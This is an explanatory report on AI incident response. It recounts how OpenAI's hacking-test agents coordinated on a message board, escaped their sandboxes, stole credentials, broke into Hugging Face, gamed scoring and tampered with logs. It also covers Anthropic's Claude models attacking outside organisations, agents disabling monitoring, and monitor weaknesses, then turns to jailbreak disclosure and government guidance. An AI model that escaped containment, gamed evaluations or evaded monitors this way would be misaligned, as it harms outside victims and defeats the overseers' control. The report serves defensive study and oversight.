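The response dealt with the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly, but did nothing about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says its incident detection and response leaders did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. If the leaders had known this, they could have asked why agents in separate tests were cooperating and whether the agents would look for another way out. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

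Two other facts would have helped whoever made that decision, because a software patch cannot remove behavior that a model has learned. First, OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Second, the company's later review found that the model probed its surroundings more often as one of its training runs went on and sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

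The test was also faulty. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If maintenance staff had removed them, or let agents report a task as impossible without losing points, the agents would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

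Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart. They used another flaw in Artifactory that nobody knew about, so OpenAI could not have patched it. However, staff could have set an alarm for connections from Artifactory to unapproved addresses without knowing about the flaw. The agents set up a new message board that afternoon and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

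### From the alert on 19 July to the shutdown

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the announcement with the company's own tests.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. The table lists some of what the agents did in the meantime.

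| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0:00 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2:40 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | 3:56 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 16:48 | 4:45 | An agent creates another administrator account in Artifactory |
| 17:34 | 5:31 | An agent solves its assigned test task |
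| 17:37 | 5:34 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The 19 July alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI does not say when someone first read the 19 July alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay passed before anyone read it and how much was spent investigating.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They had also preserved files from an outside storage account the agents had been using, and found credentials for Hugging Face in those files.

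Two of these credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because some Hugging Face logins were publicly exposed and anyone could have collected them. The three matches together left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same agents. If OpenAI had deleted the files before copying them, finding the connection might have taken longer.

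OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. To shut down a model completely, a company needs a list of every place it is in use.

### New rules for stopping agents

The August report describes a protocol for responding to misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with the instructions or goals people have given a model. The table lists four of the protocol's rules alongside events from that summer. In August, OpenAI already had the paging system and the 30-minute rule but was still working out the severity triggers and decision rights.

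| Rule | What it requires | An event it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | A list of behaviours staff must escalate, such as evading limits or unauthorised contact between agents, with a set response for each level | The message board that a team saw in May |
| Decision rights | A statement of who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | The restart on 7 July |
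| Round-the-clock paging | The most severe alerts page staff at any hour | The alert early on Sunday 19 July |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The advice on 27 June to let the test continue |

On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff need a good reason to let a test continue after a severe alert. "It is only a hacking test" would not have been a good reason, because the alert was genuine. However, the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed an internal network scan as a severe alert.

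OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the safety, security and research teams all receive the page and are expected to pause the activity themselves if they cannot rule out a real problem. The August technical report adds that OpenAI is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

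The company also now monitors more of its work. Automated systems examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored its staff's own use of advanced models and frontier training runs. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". The new system covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

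OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its hacking filters during ExploitGym, but that reason did not apply to monitoring the agents, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not change a model's score. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. To limit the cost, simple detectors check every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive systems.

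False alarms also take up staff time and interrupt harmless work. Suppose a company's agents complete 50,000 sessions a day and one in 5,000 wrongly sets off a top-level alert. Staff receive ten false pages a day, each of which can occupy three teams for half an hour. If they can conclusively dismiss only eight, the company pauses the other two sessions, although they are harmless. Managers may accept this during a crisis and later raise the alert threshold to spare their staff, so somebody should check which real alerts a higher threshold would miss.

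OpenAI has since made it faster to stop its research models once someone decides to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which these models produce output and halts that output within 35 seconds of the decision. If the system itself fails, the models stop, so a technical fault could interrupt a lot of research, but an agent cannot keep running by disabling the system.

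On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards in three stages (research, internal use and public release) and listed the 35-second halt under research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, adds that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model on the internet, so nobody has to read an alert or make a decision first.

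For other events, most of the delay comes before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to assess it, so agents could keep running for about an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers. An hour would still have been much better than the actual delay on 19 July, because a pause by 13:03 UTC would have come 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

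Agents may also interfere with monitoring. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI therefore also needs barriers that work when no alert arrives. It found weaknesses in those barriers too when it used its strongest models to attack its new training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

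### The argument about hindsight

Some security specialists concluded from OpenAI's report that the main failure was in the company's incident response. Jake Williams, an adviser to the security research firm IANS, argues in the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team knew the company's agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS adviser, welcomed the report's publication but said its details made OpenAI look worse. She also criticised OpenAI for telling other defenders to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do.

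OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes the company as saying "should have", which would be a clearer admission of fault, but the technical report uses "could have". OpenAI adds that the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the danger in May was clear only in hindsight. A few notes between agents did not make an attack on another company an obvious next step, and OpenAI reports no earlier case of agents mounting such an attack together. That argument is weaker for 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to get further into the network. It is weakest for 7 July, when the company restarted the tests after finding that agents had taken control of one of its servers. The measures it lists for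 5 and 6 July are repairs and restrictions, and include no new monitoring of the agents. The leaders' ignorance of the message board was also a failure of communication, since the responders of 27 June could have told them about it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built that monitoring after studying the attack, and detecting a known attack is much easier than detecting an unfamiliar one.

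### METR's review

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at its offices for a total of six days and published their findings on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

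Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The review examined the agents' behaviour and does not settle whether OpenAI's staff responded properly. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, while the published review covers 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs in May and the delay on 19 July. A full investigation would also examine which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. METR says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though a shorter inquiry can establish basic facts.

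### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or threatens the community as a whole. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

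Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's timeline is likely to matter to that claim because it shows what staff had seen before the restart on 7 July. The lawsuit already cites other safety findings that OpenAI published. Companies may conclude that a detailed postmortem is a legal risk, although an incomplete one would make it harder for others to prevent similar incidents.

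OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". The court has not yet ruled on the state's claims.

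### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. An outside partner supplied the tests, and its faulty setup had left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

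OpenAI had received alerts and acted on them too slowly or too narrowly, whereas Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. Each run had involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, but it missed a group it should have included. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR and found another incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

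In September, Anthropic described a much wider search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This method is slower and more expensive than an alarm on the network connection, and it comes too late to stop an incident, but it can find incidents the alarms missed.

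Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude often called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on that written reasoning.

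In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To test the model's explanation, investigators restarted it from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

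Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns. A single run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it will stop next time.

These findings matter for OpenAI's new rules, which rely partly on reading models' reasoning. Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. These tests, like OpenAI's, used known cases. A team that uses reasoning monitors should also have alarms that don't depend on the model's reasoning, such as one triggered by a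 connection to an outside address.

Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it now sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Isolation cannot help when testers deliberately connect a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute did this with Mythos 5, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

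Anthropic gave METR more time than OpenAI did, under an agreement that runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. METR could therefore ask staff what they knew and when, as well as what the models did.

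## Carnegie Mellon's AI security incident response team: coordinating flaw reports

When OpenAI's responders found a flaw in Artifactory in July 2026, they knew whom to tell because one company, JFrog, made the software. But a flaw in a chatbot may also exist in competitors' models and in any product that uses them. In that case, someone has to find all the suppliers, warn them privately and set a date for telling the public. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has coordinated disclosure for ordinary software for decades, and in 2023 it set up a team for AI.

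### The team and its sponsors

The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988, was the world's first computer security incident response team, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. By 2023 it was receiving many reports about AI, including reports of attacks on data and of outsiders scanning to learn how a model worked. Greg Touhill, director of the institute's CERT division, described these reports in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. He wanted to rethink incident response for AI because it was hard to tell an attack from a defect or to recreate a fault.

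The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute announced it on 28 November. Touhill named the Defense and Homeland Security departments as the team's sponsors, and both already supported the institute. The Defense Department sponsors the institute as a whole, and Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, acknowledges Homeland Security funding for its work on disclosure among many suppliers.

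The team combines system and database administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat researchers. Its leader must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. AISIRT concentrates on AI that defence and national security organisations use, but Touhill said it also takes reports from industry and consumers.

An organisation under attack can ask the team to help it understand what is happening and decide what to do. The CERT division exchanges information with more than 3,900 companies, so its staff may have seen a similar attack elsewhere. The team's published role is to analyse, advise and coordinate, so the victim's own staff still have to cut off the intruder, revoke credentials and restore the service, or hire specialists to help, as Hugging Face did.

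### From a private report to a public notice

Anyone can report an AI flaw through CERT/CC's website, which also takes reports about ordinary software. CERT/CC manages the cases on a platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Two cases from 2025 illustrate the process. Both involved jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The first was a jailbreak of GPT-4o that researcher Dave Kuszmar had reported. CERT/CC tested it before publishing a notice on 30 January. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the tester's request with a warning that it broke the usage policy, then answered it anyway. A tester who checked only for the warning might have concluded that the safeguard worked. In the notice, CERT/CC included a reply from OpenAI and reported that the company had mitigated the flaw, but did not mention a second test to confirm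 this.

The second case involved many more companies. Kuszmar and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, each found a jailbreak that worked almost word for word on competing chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. CERT/CC published it on 25 April, after contacting the suppliers on different dates.

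| Supplier | Date of warning | Days until publication | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

X had about a third as long to prepare as the companies that CERT/CC contacted first. CERT/CC does not explain why it warned some companies later or how it chose the publication date. Coordinators usually try to agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone keeps the flaw secret while the suppliers repair it. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Waiting for the slowest supplier leaves users of all the other products uninformed, but publishing early can help attackers.

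Customers could learn from the finished notice that the problem was widespread, but not which chatbots were now safer. CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had made statements and changed their services, but the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. Others may have replied privately. The notice also lists DeepSeek among the affected services but gives its status for one of the jailbreaks as "Not Affected".

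### Why AI flaws are harder to coordinate

A coordinator may fail to reproduce a real flaw because the flaw appears only sometimes. If a jailbreak works in one attempt out of 20, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Testing seven suppliers' products this thoroughly takes 413 attempts, and the tester has to repeat them after the repairs.

Touhill went further and said that nobody can return to the exact moment a generative model failed, because the model keeps learning and its data keeps changing. That is too sweeping, since a supplier that has kept the model version, settings and retrieved documents can recreate the conditions fairly closely. An outside coordinator usually has none of these, and the supplier may change the service before anyone has tested the report.

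It also matters how the person who found the flaw accessed the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which customers can use through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product. Each route may have its own settings and filters. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model, its version, the route and the user's location, but most reporting forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

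When several companies share a model, they can disagree about who should fix a flaw. The developer may blame a harmful answer on the product's filters, while the company that sells the product blames the model, so the coordinator has to contact both. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix EchoLeak alone because it ran the entire service.

Finally, a flaw in a model may have no CVE number, the catalogue number that security teams use to look up flaws. Cullen's (2025) record of the April case lists none. Staff at the Software Engineering Institute had foreseen this difficulty, and the institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers.

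Few entries in the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities concern AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* used AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. Attacks specific to AI made up 0.52% of them, or roughly 670. Another 1.05% were conventional flaws in software that AI systems depend on. The catalogue's rules exclude many flaws in models, so these figures do not show that such flaws are rare.

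### From the lessons of 2024 to the workload of 2026

Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny, who now directs the institute's threat analysis, presented the team's early lessons at the RSA security conference in 2024. Their main conclusion was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They had found flaws throughout AI systems, not only in the models, and thought established security procedures needed adapting rather than replacing. Touhill had told Federal News Network that some of the reported problems were "self-inflicted wounds", which developers rushing to market could have avoided by following ordinary software engineering practice.

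Infosecurity Magazine's account of the talk doesn't include the number of cases, so it is hard to judge how much experience these lessons are based on. The speakers called the field young, and McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

CERT/CC's recent notices fit their main conclusion. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notices from 7 August to 16 September 2026, and three of them concern AI tools. One is about Hugging Face's Transformers library, which saved code from outside sources to a user's disk before checking that the user had consented. The others concern ExLlamaV3, a program for running language models, and Seer, an AI debugging tool from Sentry. All three flaws are in named software products, which a supplier can repair in the usual way.

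Another lesson from 2024 was that good tools for finding vulnerabilities did not yet exist. Two years later, AI models were finding so many flaws in ordinary software that people struggled to handle the reports. Participants in a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described more work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August, and that in July the US government had made VINCE the core of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the repair of software flaws. Reports about AI systems therefore compete for attention on a platform that is taking in many more reports about other software.

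### FLARE-AI

The idea for a common AI reporting system came from a 2024 workshop where McIlvenny spoke. The resulting proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), warned that many researchers kept flaws to themselves or told only one of the affected developers. Longpre and colleagues then compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and the amount of information they collected varied widely.

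| Reporting form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | Security flaws in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's security form | Security flaws in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | Security flaws in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any AI system | 6 | 17–30 |

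Their own system, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), is a website that creates one report for several recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, since even possessing it can be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear.

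The site then produces a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive it. The person reporting the flaw decides where to send the file, or can download it without sending it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

Flaw reports can be sent to VINCE, among other recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review these reports. If a report warrants it, they look for other products with the same weakness, contact the suppliers and arrange disclosure. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

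Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws. The developers used the researchers' comments to improve the form but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

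A short form also moves some of the work to the recipient. FLARE-AI requires 6 fields, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's own form, so staff may have to ask for missing details, which they cannot do if the report is anonymous. When a report goes to ten companies at once, a coordinator still has to get them to agree on an embargo date, or one company could publish while the other nine are still working on repairs.

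### One reporting channel or two

Security teams and AI developers disagree about whether harmful model behaviour, such as a jailbreak or dangerous medical advice, should be reported through the same channel as security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the technical case for separation. The CVE system covers weaknesses that violate a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that responds to a manipulative prompt is still calculating its output as designed, so NVIDIA places the fault in the application that failed to control access or filter the answer. A CVE entry should also help users find and repair a specific product, but an entry stating that a model can be tricked would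 apply to nearly every model and give users no fix to install. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models with a hidden trigger planted during training, because users can identify the affected weights and stop using them.

The repairs can also differ. Google argues that problems with a model's content need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or learn whether anyone had acted on the report.

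Others want a separate process because they think the security channel requires too little. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a dedicated process for judging a model against its developer's published description of its purpose. A biased hiring model could then count as flawed even without an attacker. *Position* (2024) likewise argues that established disclosure methods do not fit AI security.

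The argument for a single reporting channel is that the person who finds a flaw often cannot tell what kind it is. Text that makes a simple chatbot give a rude answer might make an assistant with access to email reveal private messages. If the person chooses the wrong inbox, nobody may act on the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

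A shared channel could also warn other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but researchers must sign non-disclosure agreements that may prevent them from telling other affected developers. Anthropic's newer scheme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers inform other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify every affected developer at the same time.

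Separating the decision to accept a report from the decision to catalogue it would resolve much of the disagreement. NVIDIA objects to giving models CVE numbers, but it does not object to telling a coordinator about jailbreaks. CERT/CC handled the April 2025 jailbreaks without a CVE number and still reached seven suppliers. A single place to send reports, backed by different specialists and records, would let people report a flaw without classifying it first.

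The sorting would still take a lot of work. FLARE-AI's question about bad intentions will not reliably separate the two kinds of flaw, because someone could misuse almost any fault in a chatbot. The coordinator would also need people who can judge the harm. AISIRT's engineers and threat researchers are well suited to assess a leaked password, but a clinician would need to assess a report that a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions.

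## Government guidance and reporting laws

CERT/CC handles reports of flaws. A company in the United States whose AI system is under attack can get help from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. Reporting under the playbook is voluntary. Legal duties to report come mainly from the European Union and the American states, and apply to developers of the largest models, suppliers of AI for sensitive uses, and any company that leaks personal data.

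### The collaborative playbook

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies, wrote the playbook after two tabletop exercises in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies attended the first, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Cisco, which took part, lists OpenAI, Amazon, NVIDIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the participants in *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*. At the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA has published the scenarios so other organisations can use them in their own drills.

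The Reston exercise covered only incidents that disrupt an AI system's behaviour and require intervention. If a thief copied a model's weights, the incident might not qualify, because the model would keep working as before.

The playbook asks companies to describe how they detected an incident, which AI systems it affected, what the attacker did, what technical traces remain and how they responded. It also invites them to report suspicious activity and new weaknesses before any damage is done. A company can limit who sees its report by marking it with a Traffic Light Protocol colour, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). CISA checks the information, compares it with what it already knows, and sends warnings and advice to other companies, agencies and foreign partners as the marking allows.

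The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", meaning the information needed to describe or recognise a threat. Nobody can sue a company for sharing these as the law requires, and agencies cannot release them under freedom of information laws or use them to regulate the company's lawful activities. Before sharing, the company must remove personal details it knows are not directly related to the threat.

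This protection covers only the act of sharing, so a customer can still sue over the weak security that let the attacker in. The law is also better suited to attacks than to malfunctions, and it is less clear whether a description of an agent that broke its limits unprompted would count as a threat indicator.

The protection may also expire soon. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck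 in Senate stalemate*). A team should ask its lawyers whether the law is in force before it shares anything.

The playbook seems to be current, although the evidence is indirect. In May 2026, NIST staff took their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from it, and Nelson described the definition as shared with CISA. This shows that officials still consult the playbook, but not that companies send reports under it.

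In November 2026, CISA added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its general reporting form (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The new form also has fewer duplicate questions and should help analysts decide which reports are urgent and which attacks might be linked (Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Companies that copied the old questions into their own procedures should update those procedures.

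### NIST's task under the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards, frameworks and equipment of incident response teams. Slides by Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's example of "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. A conventional kit copies disks and records network traffic. For an AI system, responders would also need tools to copy prompts, search indexes and model versions.

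In May 2026, NIST planned two workstreams. One would update its incident response guidance for attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for handling AI misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. A hospital model that missed cases of sepsis might fall within that scope, but a store's AI assistant that falsely promised refunds probably would not.

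More than 400 people attended the workshop where NIST presented these plans. NIST published its findings on 2 November. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the update of SP 800-61, the standard American guide, as future work, and also mentions evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, most response teams had no revised guide.

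### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for developers of advanced models to use in handling control incidents. The release came three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The document uses the term "super intelligence", which Johnson (2026) describes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* as the government's preferred term for AI.

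| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; a trained and organised response team |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; stopping the activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

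The technical advice is to limit each agent's access, network connections and contact with other agents to what its task needs, to have a fast way to stop it, and to expect it to find any weakness in its environment.

The definitions affect how a team sorts its alerts. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, such as through prompt injection. But when an agent starts emailing files to a stranger, responders do not yet know whether an attacker told it to. They should contain it the same way in either case and classify the incident later.

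A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies should write criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. Without criteria, staff are likely to treat a near-miss as a curiosity, as may have happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

The agencies have postponed creating a common scoring system, so each company has to devise its own. They suggest considering both the agent's actions and the effect on systems inside and outside the company. The events of 27 June and 5 July at OpenAI would have scored low on a scale based only on outside harm, because the agents had not yet broken into another company. Counting the agents' control of an internal server as well would have raised the rating for 5 July to severe.

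Drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Many exercises end when the system is working again, so staff never practise reporting. A better drill would continue until someone had written a notice to an affected company and found the right person there to receive it.

The practices also call for a channel for outsiders to report what a company's agents have done. The channel helps only if the victim can tell whose agents they were, which Hugging Face could not do during the attack. It would help more in a case like the visa forms Anthropic's model filed, if the model had left an identifiable address.

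The numbered steps put evidence collection before shutdown, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the two as consecutive steps. Teams should not follow that order when agents are still spreading. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents kept gaining access to more systems until responders began stopping them. A mechanism that pauses agents and preserves their memory and files avoids most of the conflict between collecting evidence and stopping agents quickly, but a company has to build it before an incident.

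OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have satisfied the practice on recovery, because the repairs did not address the agents' behaviour. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart work, after being briefed on the risks. At OpenAI, an executive's approval would have added little unless the responders had also told the executive what they knew.

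The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Fixed alarms and spot checks by people can reduce this dependence.

### How far the practices reach

The practices are written for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but in its press release NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation using such AI to adopt them.

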